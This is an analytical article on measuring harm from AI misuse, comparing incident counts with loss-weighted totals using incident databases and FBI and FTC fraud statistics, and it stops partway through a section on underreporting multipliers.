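# Counting incidents versus weighting losses when measuring harm from AI misuse

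## What a measure of misuse harm has to specify

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others, for example through fraud, hacking or extortion. Governments, insurers and AI companies want to know how much harm it does, partly because they have to choose which safeguards to build first. They can count the incidents, add up the money lost, or estimate how many people an attack reaches and how badly it hurts them. These methods often produce different rankings of the same threats.

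In a hypothetical year, criminals use AI tools to carry out 10,000 small attacks costing $100 each and 50 large ones costing $100,000 each. The small attacks might be fake online shops, and the large ones might be phone calls that use a cloned voice to persuade a company's finance staff to transfer money.

| | Attacks | Loss from each | Total loss | Share of attacks | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
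| Small | 10,000 | $100 | $1 million | 99.5% | 17% |
| Large | 50 | $100,000 | $5 million | 0.5% | 83% |

Someone ranking by count would tackle the fake shops first, while someone ranking by money would start with the phone calls, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly. Count and money also produce different rankings in recorded crime. Phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or other sensitive data) is among the most frequent complaints to the FBI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. But it is not on the FBI's list of the ten costliest types of internet crime in 2025, which investment fraud tops with $8.6 billion.

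### Terms

The definition of misuse above requires intent, but not every source does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large group of researchers, requires it, defining malicious use in its glossary as using something to cause harm intentionally. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, instead codes a case as misuse when someone used a system in a way that did not fit the provider's intended purpose, even if the system worked as designed. That definition includes careless users who meant no harm. Read literally, it also excludes a chatbot that criminals build and sell for writing scams, since the buyer is using it as the provider intended. Two datasets can therefore both have a "misuse" column but classify cases like these differently.

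An incident is one recorded harmful event or attempt, but data sources differ on what counts. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper, Perset and Aranda (2024) reserve the word for actual harm. That harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss treated as damage to property. Events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, are "hazards". So if a bank blocks the transfer in the cloned-voice case, the event is a hazard under the OECD definitions, but a police force that logs attempted fraud would count it as a crime.

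Severity is the size of the harm from one incident, measured either in money or as a rating. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses MIT incident data with ratings from 1 to 5. It treats the ratings as ordinal, meaning a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding such ratings gives a total with no clear meaning, so the paper uses the number of incidents at each level instead. The arithmetic below requires severity to be measured in money or on some other scale where several small harms can equal a large one.

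Victim exposure is the number of people an attack reaches and the chance that it harms each of them. If the fake shops advertised to 2 million people and 10,000 paid, the chance was 0.5%. If the voice-cloners called 1,000 companies and fooled 50, the chance was 5%.

Expected loss is the expected number of successful attacks in a period multiplied by the average loss from each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of successes into how many attackers there are, how many attempts each makes in a year, and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Twenty groups making 50 attempts each, with a 5% success rate, produce the 50 large attacks in the example. At $100,000 per attack, the expected loss is $5 million.

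### Total loss as a sum

Write N for the number of incidents in a period and X₁, X₂ and so on for the loss from each. The total loss S is then

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Actuaries call this the collective risk model, and it is their standard way of representing the total claims on an insurer. Before the period begins, both the number of terms and the size of each one are unknown. Suppose, though, that the size of a loss has nothing to do with how many losses there are. If exactly n incidents happen, the expected total is n times the average loss E[X]. Averaging over all the values that n might take gives

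E[S] = E[N] × E[X]

For the made-up year, that is 10,050 attacks at an average of about $597, or $6 million. The count and the average loss have to use the same unit. The large attacks come to $5 million either as 50 successes at $100,000 or as 1,000 attempts at $5,000, but multiplying 1,000 attempts by $100,000 would overstate the loss twentyfold. E[X] can also be hard to estimate when a few huge losses make up much of the total.

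Multiplying the mean number of attacks by their mean size can misstate the expected loss when number and size are correlated. Suppose half of all months are quiet, with 100 attacks averaging $1,000, and the other half are busy, with a mass campaign that raises the number to 300 and lowers the average to $200. The mean number of attacks is 200 a month, and the mean of the two monthly averages is $600, which multiply to $120,000. But quiet months cost $100,000 and busy ones $60,000, so the expected monthly loss is $80,000.

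Averaging over attacks instead of months fixes the error. Four hundred attacks cost $160,000, or $400 each, and 200 times $400 is $80,000. *Severity estimation in dependent collective risk models* (Blier-Wong, 2026) proves the general version: the expected total equals the expected number of claims times the mean of a claim drawn at random from the whole pool, where policies with more claims carry more weight. But the pooled average does not measure what a claim costs when policies get no extra weight for claiming often. In a simulation of a million insurance policies where frequent claimants also tended to have larger claims, treating the pool as an unbiased sample overstated that figure by roughly 25%, and collecting more data would not have corrected the error.

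A pooled average loss per attack also misleads anyone predicting what a safeguard will do. Suppose a new filter cuts attacks in busy months from 300 to 100, which halves the mean across all months from 200 to 100. At the pooled average of $400 per attack, the expected loss would also halve, to $40,000. It falls only to $60,000, because the filter removes cheap attacks and leaves the expensive ones.

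Insurers also face this problem. *Designing a Bonus-Malus system reflecting the claim size* (2020) criticises the widespread practice of adjusting car premiums by the number of past claims alone, and cites studies that found a statistically significant link between the number and size of car insurance claims. Blier-Wong describes the link as typically negative, with frequent claimants tending to make smaller claims. A similar pattern seems plausible for AI misuse, at least where AI makes small attacks easy to run in bulk, but the link could be positive for a tool that helps attackers find more targets and richer ones.

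### Unit, period, bearer and recovery

The choice of unit alone can reverse a ranking. If one gang ran all 10,000 fake-shop scams as a single campaign, and the analyst counts campaigns, the small attacks drop from 99.5% of incidents to about 2% (1 in 51). Their share of losses stays at 17%. The OECD's definition allows either count, because it covers both a single event and a "series of events". Perset and Aranda add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

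Counting victims gives yet another total, because criminals return to the same people. A person who is defrauded twice counts as one victim but two incidents. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes recovery scams, in which fake law firms or officials offer to get back money that victims lost to cryptocurrency fraud. The FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about recovery scams in 2025.

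Mixing several units is worse than using a single awkward one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, builds an index of incidents and criticises it for combining realised harms, misuse attempts that companies thwarted, and allegations from lawsuits. The index would rise if a company banned more accounts, even if nobody suffered more harm.

The measurement period matters most for slow crimes and rare ones. Investment frauds often last a long time. A victim who pays $10,000 a month from October to March and complains in April has lost $30,000 in each calendar year if losses are counted when paid, but $60,000 in the second year if they are counted when reported. If a rare attack happens 50 times a year at random, about 38% of weeks will have none, so an analyst looking at weekly figures could easily conclude that the costliest threat in the example had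 gone away.

A measure also has to specify whose losses it includes. When a bank refunds a defrauded customer, the loss moves to the bank, so measured harm to households falls while measured harm to society stays the same. A total that adds the customer's reported loss to the bank's write-off counts the same money twice. A company's bill for investigating a break-in belongs in some measures but not others. National statistics usually leave out losses abroad, which matters for crimes that easily cross borders.

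Finally, a measure has to specify whether it counts gross losses or losses net of recovered money. An FBI team that works with banks to freeze fraudulent transfers froze hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Gross losses better measure attackers' success, while net losses better measure what victims ultimately lose. A programme of freezes and refunds would appear to achieve nothing if it were evaluated by gross losses, however much money it returned.

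### AI involvement and uplift

All of these choices would arise for ordinary fraud. A measure of harm from AI misuse must also specify whether it counts harm with AI involvement, which is all harm from attacks in which somebody used AI, or uplift, which is the increase in harm over what the same attackers would have caused without the AI system.

A claim about uplift has to state its baseline. Suppose the criminals used cloned voices in all 50 large attacks, and that without AI they would have hired human impersonators and carried out 40, at the same average loss. Losses with AI involvement are $5 million and the uplift is $1 million. Now suppose a new voice model came out that year, and that the gangs would have carried out 48 attacks with the older models alone. The uplift from the new model is $200,000. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the risk that a model adds beyond existing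 models and other technologies its marginal risk. A developer deciding whether to release the new model needs the $200,000 figure, while a government asking how voice cloning as a whole has affected fraud needs the $1 million figure.

Most available statistics measure AI involvement. The FBI's first separate figure for AI in 2025 is $893 million in losses across 22,364 complaints, which the trade news site PPC Land describes as schemes "referencing AI". This figure could overstate or understate uplift, because some of those people would have lost their money to a human caller anyway, and other victims never realised that a machine had written to them.

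A high degree of AI involvement in an attack does not establish how much harm the AI added. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an AI developer's account from November 2025 of an attacker who automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. This saved the attacker a lot of labour, but the extra harm depends on whether the attacker would have broken in anyway and on what they did with the time saved.

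Phishing shows how uplift can lag behind involvement. Language models write convincing emails cheaply, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) note in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. They guess that writing the email was never what limited phishing, but allow that adoption might be gradual. Later evidence tends to support gradual adoption. The *International AI Safety Report* judges AI very likely to have contributed to the growth of phishing and deepfake attacks between 2024 and 2025. It rates AI's contribution as limited for stolen data and credentials, and warns that better detection could account for some of the observed increases in attacks.

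Nobody can observe the world without AI, so uplift is always an estimate. Murray and colleagues first use historical rates and case studies to estimate each factor (attackers, attempts, chance of success, damage) for attackers with little or no AI. They then ask experts how AI of a given ability would change each factor. Involvement is much easier to record, which is probably why that figure gets published.

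### Trends, comparisons and priorities

How much any of this matters depends on what the measure is for. An analyst who wants to detect a trend can use a source that misses most incidents, provided it misses the same share every year. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). If the Index recorded a tenth of all incidents in both years, the 55% growth would be right even though both counts are far too low. If the share it recorded rose from 10% to 15.5%, the true number of incidents would have barely changed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also uses its own noisy index to compare trends. It finds that AI usage is growing substantially faster than incidents, but states that this has no bearing on the absolute level of risk or on how losses are distributed.

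Comparing two threats requires coverage to be similar across threats as well as across years. If one in ten scam victims and one in two extortion victims come forward, 100 reports of each represent 1,000 scams and 200 extortions. The two harms also need a common scale. Money provides one for theft but not, for example, for fake sexual images.

Allocating effort is the most demanding use of a harm measure, because it depends on how much harm a given safeguard would prevent. Lukošiūtė and Swanda think the field has misallocated effort before. By their count, more than 7,700 papers citing one 2013 article deal with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the gradient-based version of the technique to cause harm in a working system.

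Even a perfect table of losses would not be enough to choose between defenses. In the made-up year, $200,000 might buy either a filter that stops 80% of the fake shops or a payment delay that stops 10% of the cloned-voice thefts. The filter would prevent $800,000 of losses and the delay $500,000, even though fake shops cause only 17% of the total.

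## Counting incidents, and what the counts can show

Two of the best-known records of AI harm are the AI Incident Database, which human editors maintain, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the OECD compiles with language models. Both draw mainly on news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, while the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The two probably rely on many of the same news sources, so much of the gap comes from how each project turns articles into entries.

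### How an event becomes an entry

An entry in the AI Incident Database starts when someone submits a source, usually a news article. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues report, 84% came from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in articles they happen to read. An editor then applies a five-question test from Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026). The source must describe a specific event, identify an AI system, show that the system helped cause the event, show harm or a credible near miss, and offer adequate evidence.

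To judge causation, the editor asks whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A cloned-voice theft presumably counts as an incident even if the gang would otherwise have hired a human impersonator, because that theft would have happened differently. The database therefore records AI involvement rather than uplift.

Next the editor looks for duplicates. The editor adds a second article about the same event, or a later lawsuit or fine, to the existing record as a further report. A separate event with the same AI system, a similar cause and a similar harm can become a "variant" of an earlier incident instead of a new one. Otherwise the editor opens a new incident and tags the developer, the user, the victims and the systems involved. Sorting incidents by cause or type of harm is a separate step. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*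 (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used labels from a language-model tool for this. The tool's developers acknowledge on the AI Incident Database website that it still misclassifies some incidents.

The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the OECD's automated process. Each day, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles and groups those about the same event into clusters, about 1,000 of which concern AI. A small language model discards the clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then label each article separately, and the cluster takes the majority label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, for example, the cluster becomes a hazard even if its summary looked like an incident. The software then finds the ten most similar existing entries, and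 a model decides whether to merge the new one with any of them. The document gives the total as about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another.

The software adds articles to an entry for only four days after the event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it (a malfunction rather than misuse). They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns.

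Fraud campaigns are especially easy to count as either one incident or several. Suppose a gang uses one deepfake video of a finance minister to sell a fake investment in three countries, and 400 people pay. Atherton and McGregor let editors record this as one incident if a source presents it as a single operation. They also allow extra entries for parts of the campaign that have their own documented victim, date or place. One article can support both kinds of entry. With one well-reported victim in each country, the campaign could therefore become four incidents, one for the whole operation and one for each country. The OECD's monitor might record one entry, or several if newspapers return to the story weeks later. Police could receive up to 400 complaints.

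A single entry can also cover a huge number of victims. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for deepfake investment scams against US residents and found 13 entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025. A language model then estimated from the text that between 13 and 1,101 people had lost money for 2024, and between 23 and 970,166 for 2025. We can infer almost nothing about the number of victims from the 62% rise in entries.

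### The case for counting

Even so, counting has advantages over adding up losses. An analyst can count fake sexual images, stolen passwords and fraudulent transfers without deciding what each is worth. Giving every incident equal weight is still a crude valuation, but everybody can understand and reproduce it.

Counts are also much steadier. If attacks happen independently at a constant average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. In the made-up year with 10,000 fake-shop scams and 50 cloned-voice thefts, that is about 100 attacks, or 1%. For the total loss S, with λ the expected number of attacks, the variance is

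Var(S) = λ × E[X²]

Because the losses are squared, the $100,000 thefts largely determine the standard deviation of S, which is about $707,000, or 12% of the $6 million total. A 5% rise in attacks of both kinds would therefore be easy to detect in the count but too small to distinguish from random variation in the losses. One extra theft of $20 million would more than quadruple the total loss but add only one to the count.

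A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but attacks often come in campaigns, so real counts should fluctuate more. The difference is sometimes small. Abraham and colleagues found a variance only 1.2 times the mean in monthly figures for self-driving incidents.

The steadiness of the overall count can hide a large rise in losses. If the cloned-voice thefts doubled from 50 to 100, losses would rise by 83%, but the overall count would rise by only 0.5%, which is well within its normal variation. Counting each type of attack separately would reveal the increase. A count of 50 thefts has a standard deviation of about 7, so a jump to 100 would be unmistakable, even without knowing what any of the thefts cost.

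Counts can also include failed attacks. When a bank employee stops a victim from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice, the AI Incident Database can record a near harm, while a total of losses would leave the attempt out. If 1,000 calls produce 50 thefts, the calls are a much larger sample of what the attackers are doing than the thefts are. The database is modeled on aviation, where continual study of past failures has helped cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970.

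But the near-harm rule usually excludes misuse that a built-in safeguard stopped, because Atherton and McGregor require that something outside the AI system prevented the harm. A chatbot's refusal to write a scam script, for example, would normally not be recorded in the database. If AI models got better at refusing, the improvement would show up, at most, as fewer incidents.

Counts can also reveal a new method before anyone has measured the losses it causes. Abraham and colleagues show that the AI Incident Database recorded very few deepfake incidents through 2022, and that monthly numbers surged in 2023. The FBI's first separate loss figures for AI cover 2025, so someone watching the incident count would have noticed the change about two years earlier, although large unmeasured losses may already have been occurring.

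Incident records can also show which kinds of harm are becoming prominent. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents and found malicious use in 198 of them, more than any other cause. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found mostly non-malicious harm. Li and colleagues think this reflects a real difference in how generative AI causes harm, but they warn that newspapers may over-report deepfake impersonations, which are sensational and easy to understand.

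### What else can raise a count

Both Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues separate three influences on a count: how much people use a technology, how often each use leads to harm, and how likely a harm is to get into the records. With the splitting of events added as a fourth, the relationship is

recorded count = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share recorded × entries per incident

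Total harm depends on the first two factors and on the average severity of an incident. So harm can double while the count stays flat, if the average incident becomes twice as severe.

Databases probably record only a small share of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an incident and a database entry: somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and disclose it, and the report then has to reach a database and meet its definition of an incident. If half of the cases reaching each filter passed it, only 1 in 64 would become an entry. Raising the pass rate at a single filter from 50% to 75% would then increase the count by half, with no change in harm.

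California offers a rare chance to check news-based counts against a fuller record, because companies that test self-driving cars there must report collisions to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation to no more than 0.20. Some mismatch is unsurprising because the database also covers other states and driver-assistance systems, but the result still suggests that news reports are a poor guide to monthly trends.

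Incident counts in the AI Incident Database can diverge from reported collisions. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from 6–8 a month to nearly zero. Over the following months, self-driving incidents in the database rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a burst of media coverage.

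Coverage can also generate more coverage. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline presented the post as a study that had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues, who include one of the database's editors, describe this as a warning about how eagerly the public takes up such statements.

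Rules and search methods also change. Some of the earliest entries in the AI Incident Database came from people searching Google and opening promising links from the first three pages of results. After two years of public submissions, the editors had a backlog of reports that did not meet the criteria for an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) therefore proposed a second category, "issues", for risks that had not yet led to a harmful event, and introduced the idea of variants. The editors' current guide dates from October 2026. The OECD replaced its older machine-learning methods with language models in November 2024 and began using them to relabel earlier entries. Until the relabelling is complete, a chart that spans November 2024 compares the results of two methods.

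Analysts can remove the effect of growth in overall coverage by tracking each topic's share of reports instead of the number of reports on it. The OECD did this in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share while others come and go or decline. But a theme's share can fall while its number of reports rises. If total reports double and a theme's share drops from 10% to 8%, the number of reports on it rises by 60%.

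### Software vulnerabilities and better detection

In computer security, better detection can raise a count without any new danger. A vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker could use, and it can go unnoticed for years. The count therefore measures how many vulnerabilities people have found and recorded, and it rises even when a defender makes everyone safer by finding and fixing one first. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an AI-related vulnerability that nobody has exploited is generally an "issue" and stays out of the incident count.

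Suppose that AI tools make flaws easier to find, and the number recorded doubles in a year from 50,000 to 100,000, while the share that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws has then risen from 700 to 1,400, which suggests that the danger has grown even though the share is unchanged. If all the additional flaws had been too obscure for attackers to use, the share would have fallen by half, to 0.7%.

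That still does not show that harm doubled. Defenders may have become better at noticing exploitation, just as they became better at finding flaws. And a flaw counts once whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand. To estimate harm, an analyst would need to know how many victims each exploited flaw had and what they lost.

### A plain count beside a severity-weighted one

Abraham and colleagues tested whether the trend changes when each incident is weighted by its severity rating. Their data covered 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, involving autonomous vehicles and related systems rather than misuse.

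| Rating | Weight | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 33 | 44% | 18% |
| Minor | 3 | 39 | 52% | 65% |
| Substantial | 10 | 3 | 4% | 17% |
| Severe | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

96% of the incidents were negligible or minor. The three substantial ones were a wildfire incident involving the navigation app Waze, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian. Abraham and colleagues calculated the number of incidents and the sum of their weights for each month, then fitted a straight line to each series. They report that the count was flat (p = 0.775) while the weighted series rose by 0.011 points a month (p = 0.078).

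A p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real trend. For the weighted trend it is about 1 in 13, which misses the conventional threshold of below 0.05, or 1 in 20. Abraham and colleagues treat the trend as a hint that incidents may be shifting towards higher impact, and recommend continued monitoring.

The hint is weaker than it looks, mainly because of the ratings. They describe impact on national security, and as Abraham and colleagues point out, known fatal crashes were not rated "severe". Those crashes include one involving a Tesla in May 2016 and one involving an Uber in March 2018, and neither is among the three incidents rated "substantial". If these two of the 75 incidents were moved from "minor" to "severe", they would together make up more than a third of the weighted total. Because both happened in the first half of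 the period, the fitted trend would also reverse, from +0.011 to about −0.005 points a month.

The finding of a flat count is also doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, incidents rise by about 44% every 37 months in a regression model designed for count data (p = 0.007). Abraham and colleagues say that the two results are not directly comparable because they measure time on different scales, but changing the time scale alters only the size of a slope, not its p-value. They also report a variance of 0.75 for the monthly counts, which implies a standard error of about 0.002 for the straight-line slope. Their estimated slope of 0.006 would then be significant, which is hard to reconcile with p = 0.775. The plain count and the weighted series quite possibly both rose.

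The method could still be useful for misuse. Plotting the two series together takes little work and shows which months to investigate, namely those where the series diverge. In this dataset the correlation between them was only 0.47, so the months with many incidents were often not the months with the worst ones. An analyst applying the method to fraud or extortion should choose a rating that measures harm to victims, and check that the worst known cases get the highest ratings before fitting any trend. The analyst should also test different weights, because the ratings only put incidents in order, and the weight of 50 could as easily have been 20 or 200. A trend that appears under only one choice of weights is weak evidence.

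### Checks before reading a rising count as rising harm

The easiest explanations to test concern how the entries were recorded. An analyst can merge entries about the same campaign, drop articles that describe general patterns, and check whether the count still rises. If the inclusion rules changed during the period, the analyst needs to relabel the older entries under the new rules or start the comparison after the change. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging tags for the same company or group can change totals without any new incident, so it also helps to record the download date.

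Counts for recent months need special care because reports arrive late. In the data that Abraham and colleagues used, the average delay was 170 days for self-driving incidents. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, but a minority of reports were slow enough that the researchers scaled up the most recent month's count by a factor of up to five. An apparent fall in the latest few months may just mean that reports have not come in yet.

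To find out whether the share of incidents that gets recorded has changed, the analyst needs a second source that does not depend on the news, such as mandatory reports or a bank's log of blocked payments. If the news-based count doubles while the bank's log stays flat, increased news coverage is the more likely explanation, provided the bank has not changed what it blocks.

Dividing the number of incidents by exposure shows whether each use of a technology has become more dangerous. US regulators recorded 537 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to about 5.5. But the total number of crashes nearly doubled, so somebody responsible for emergency services should not take much comfort from the lower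 rate.

Nobody has an equivalent of miles driven for AI misuse. Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether harm per attempt was rising for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and for deepfake investment scams, but gave up on both. Attackers do not declare their attempts, and most failures go unreported. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used a stand-in, the number of stars given to deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. Incidents reached their highest level yet from February to September 2025, at 13.2 a month, but the figure was close to its long-run average after adjustment for stars and media attention. However, people can star software they like without ever using it to defraud anyone.

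The last check is whether the typical incident has changed. Reading a random sample of entries from each period, along with the largest cases, often shows a shift from a few elaborate thefts to many small ones, or the reverse. If the number of incidents rises by half and the average loss falls by half, total losses fall by 25%.

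## Adding up losses from fraud statistics

Adding up losses requires asking victims how much money they lost. The FBI, for example, does this through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where anyone can report an online crime. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, the center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. The dollar total is loss-weighted, meaning each incident counts in proportion to the money lost.

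### Crime types by complaints and by losses

The FBI sorts complaints into 26 crime types, including "other". The table compares the three most common types with business email compromise. In this crime, criminals pose as an executive or a supplier, or break into a work email account, to get a payment sent to themselves. The cloned-voice thefts in the made-up year would belong in this category.

| Crime type | Complaints | Rank by complaints | Losses | Rank by losses | Loss per complaint |
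|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 191,561 | 1st | $216 million | 13th | $1,127 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 2nd | $122 million | 17th | $1,374 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 3rd | $8.65 billion | 1st | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 9th | $3.05 billion | 2nd | $123,005 |

Phishing accounts for 19% of complaints but 1% of losses, while investment fraud accounts for 7% of complaints and 41% of losses. Phishing has the lowest average loss of the 26 types and business email compromise has the highest. These averages include complainants who lost nothing, so those who lost money lost more on average.

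The phishing total is low partly because the FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type. Suppose a criminal uses a phishing email to steal an employee's password, then uses the employee's account to redirect a $200,000 payment. An analyst would presumably file the complaint under business email compromise, and the phishing total would not change. But a filter that caught the first email would have prevented the theft. Someone deciding whether to pay for that filter should count the thefts that begin with phishing as well as the $216 million.

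Complaints and losses can also move in opposite directions over time. Phishing complaints fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025, from 298,878 to 191,561, while phishing losses rose more than elevenfold, from $18.7 million to $215.8 million. Anyone looking only at the count would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Criminals may have become better at getting money from each victim, but changes in classification could also explain some of the rise, since the FBI warns that a complaint's crime type and loss can change during an investigation.

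Investment fraud complaints rose by 52% from 2024 to 2025 and losses rose by 32%, so the average loss fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. Total harm grew a lot even though the typical complaint may have become less serious.

Adding losses can also count the same money twice. The FBI reports $1.4 billion in losses from recovery scams, but cautions that this may include losses from the original scams. If a victim loses $100,000 to a fake investment and then pays $5,000 to a fake law firm, the second complaint might list a loss of $105,000. The FBI removes duplicate losses where it can, but analysts must first notice that two complaints include the same money.

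### Complaints that mention AI

Here are the same four crime types for the complaints that the FBI labels as AI-related.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Rank by complaints | Losses | Rank by losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 1st | $632.0 million | 1st | $145,097 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2nd | $2.9 million | 14th | $1,667 |
| Phishing | 803 | 4th | $10.3 million | 8th | $12,807 |
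| Business email compromise | 135 | 14th | $30.3 million | 2nd | $224,123 |

This time investment fraud leads on both measures. But extortion ranks 2nd by complaints and 14th by losses, and business email compromise is the reverse. Business email compromise had only 135 complaints, so one large theft could change its average loss substantially. An extra theft of $10 million would raise the category's losses by a third.

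The 26 crime types also add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million in losses, well short of the totals of 22,364 and $893 million for all AI-related complaints. Any crime type's share therefore depends on which total is used. Investment fraud makes up 19% of all AI-related complaints but 32% of those in the breakdown by type, and 71% of all losses but 79% of those in the breakdown.

The FBI does not explain the gap. The breakdown for complaints of all kinds has a similar one, leaving out 24% of complaints and 3% of losses. The simplest explanation is that many complaints never receive a crime type, since analysts add one only "as appropriate". But the FBI also says that the AI label becomes available only after someone has selected a crime type. If so, every AI-related complaint should have one.

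The FBI report gives two different totals for complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency. The AI section lists 7,623 complaints and $659 million in losses, while the cryptocurrency section lists 8,712 complaints and $742 million. The AI section therefore omits about $83 million in losses that the FBI labelled as AI-related elsewhere, which could account for most of the $95 million gap. Perhaps the FBI compiled the AI breakdown on a different date or from a smaller set of complaints. Investment fraud makes up most cryptocurrency losses, so the true figure for AI-related investment fraud is probably higher than $632 million.

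A bigger problem is that the FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI. For any type of fraud, then,

share labelled = (share using AI × share of those victims who mention it) + (share not using AI × share of those victims who mention AI anyway)

About 6% of investment fraud complaints carry the AI label. Leaving aside mistaken mentions, that share would fit either of two cases: criminals used AI in 6% of these frauds and every victim noticed, or they used it in 60% and one victim in ten noticed.

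For business email compromise the share is 0.5%, but that does not show that these criminals use AI less than investment fraudsters do. A victim who sent money after watching a celebrity deepfake may later learn that the video was fake, perhaps from a newspaper report. A finance clerk who received a well-written email has much less evidence of whether AI was used.

The FBI points out that AI-related investment losses were only $632 million out of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. This could well be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because the same gap would appear if most investment fraudsters did not use AI.

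The label can also include frauds in which nobody used AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. Its testimony to a congressional committee, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), describes cases against companies that exaggerated how much customers could earn with AI products. Someone who paid for a non-existent AI trading program would naturally mention AI in a complaint, even if a person had written every message in the scam.

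### Fraud types, contact methods and payments at the FTC

An FTC database combines reports from consumers with those from nearly 180 other sources. It contains 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses totaling $15.9 billion. As with the FBI's complaints, the category with the most reports is often not the one with the largest losses.

| Reports grouped by | Most reports | Largest losses |
|---|---|---|
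| Type of fraud | Imposter scams (over 1 million reports, $3.5 billion) | Investment scams ($7.9 billion) |
| First contact | Text messages | Social media (over $2 billion) |
| Payment method | Credit cards | Bank payments |

The contrast in contact methods affects the choice of safeguard. A phone company trying to reduce the number of scam attempts would start by filtering texts, while a regulator trying to reduce losses might start by making social media companies verify their advertisers. Ranking contact methods by median loss can suggest yet another priority. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) reports that, among people aged 60 and over, the median loss was highest for scams that began with a phone call, at $2,210, compared with $650 for social media.

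The social media figure covers the government's fiscal year, which ended in September 2025, and includes only reports that named a contact method. Two billion dollars is about 13% of the $15.9 billion lost in the calendar year, but social media's share of the losses with a known contact method could be much larger. The FTC does not give the total needed to calculate it.

A category's rank also depends on how broadly it is defined. The FTC groups imposter scams together, whereas the FBI divides similar crimes among several types. Merging five of the FBI's types (phishing, tech support scams, government impersonation, romance scams and business email compromise) would create a group with about 320,000 complaints and $7.1 billion in losses. That group would rank first by complaints and second to investment fraud by losses, as in the FTC's data. Investment fraud therefore ranks first by losses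 even when the FBI's narrower categories are combined, but by a much smaller margin.

Adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice, because the FBI passes some of its complaints to the FTC.

### Scaling up for losses that nobody reports

Most victims never contact either agency. To estimate the full loss, analysts scale up the reported figure by an underreporting multiplier. If victims report 10% of the money they lose, the multiplier is 10.

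The FTC takes its reporting rates from a study of nine of its own court cases. Company records in those cases identified the affected customers, so the researcher could check how many of them had complained. On average, 2.0% had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. None of the cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

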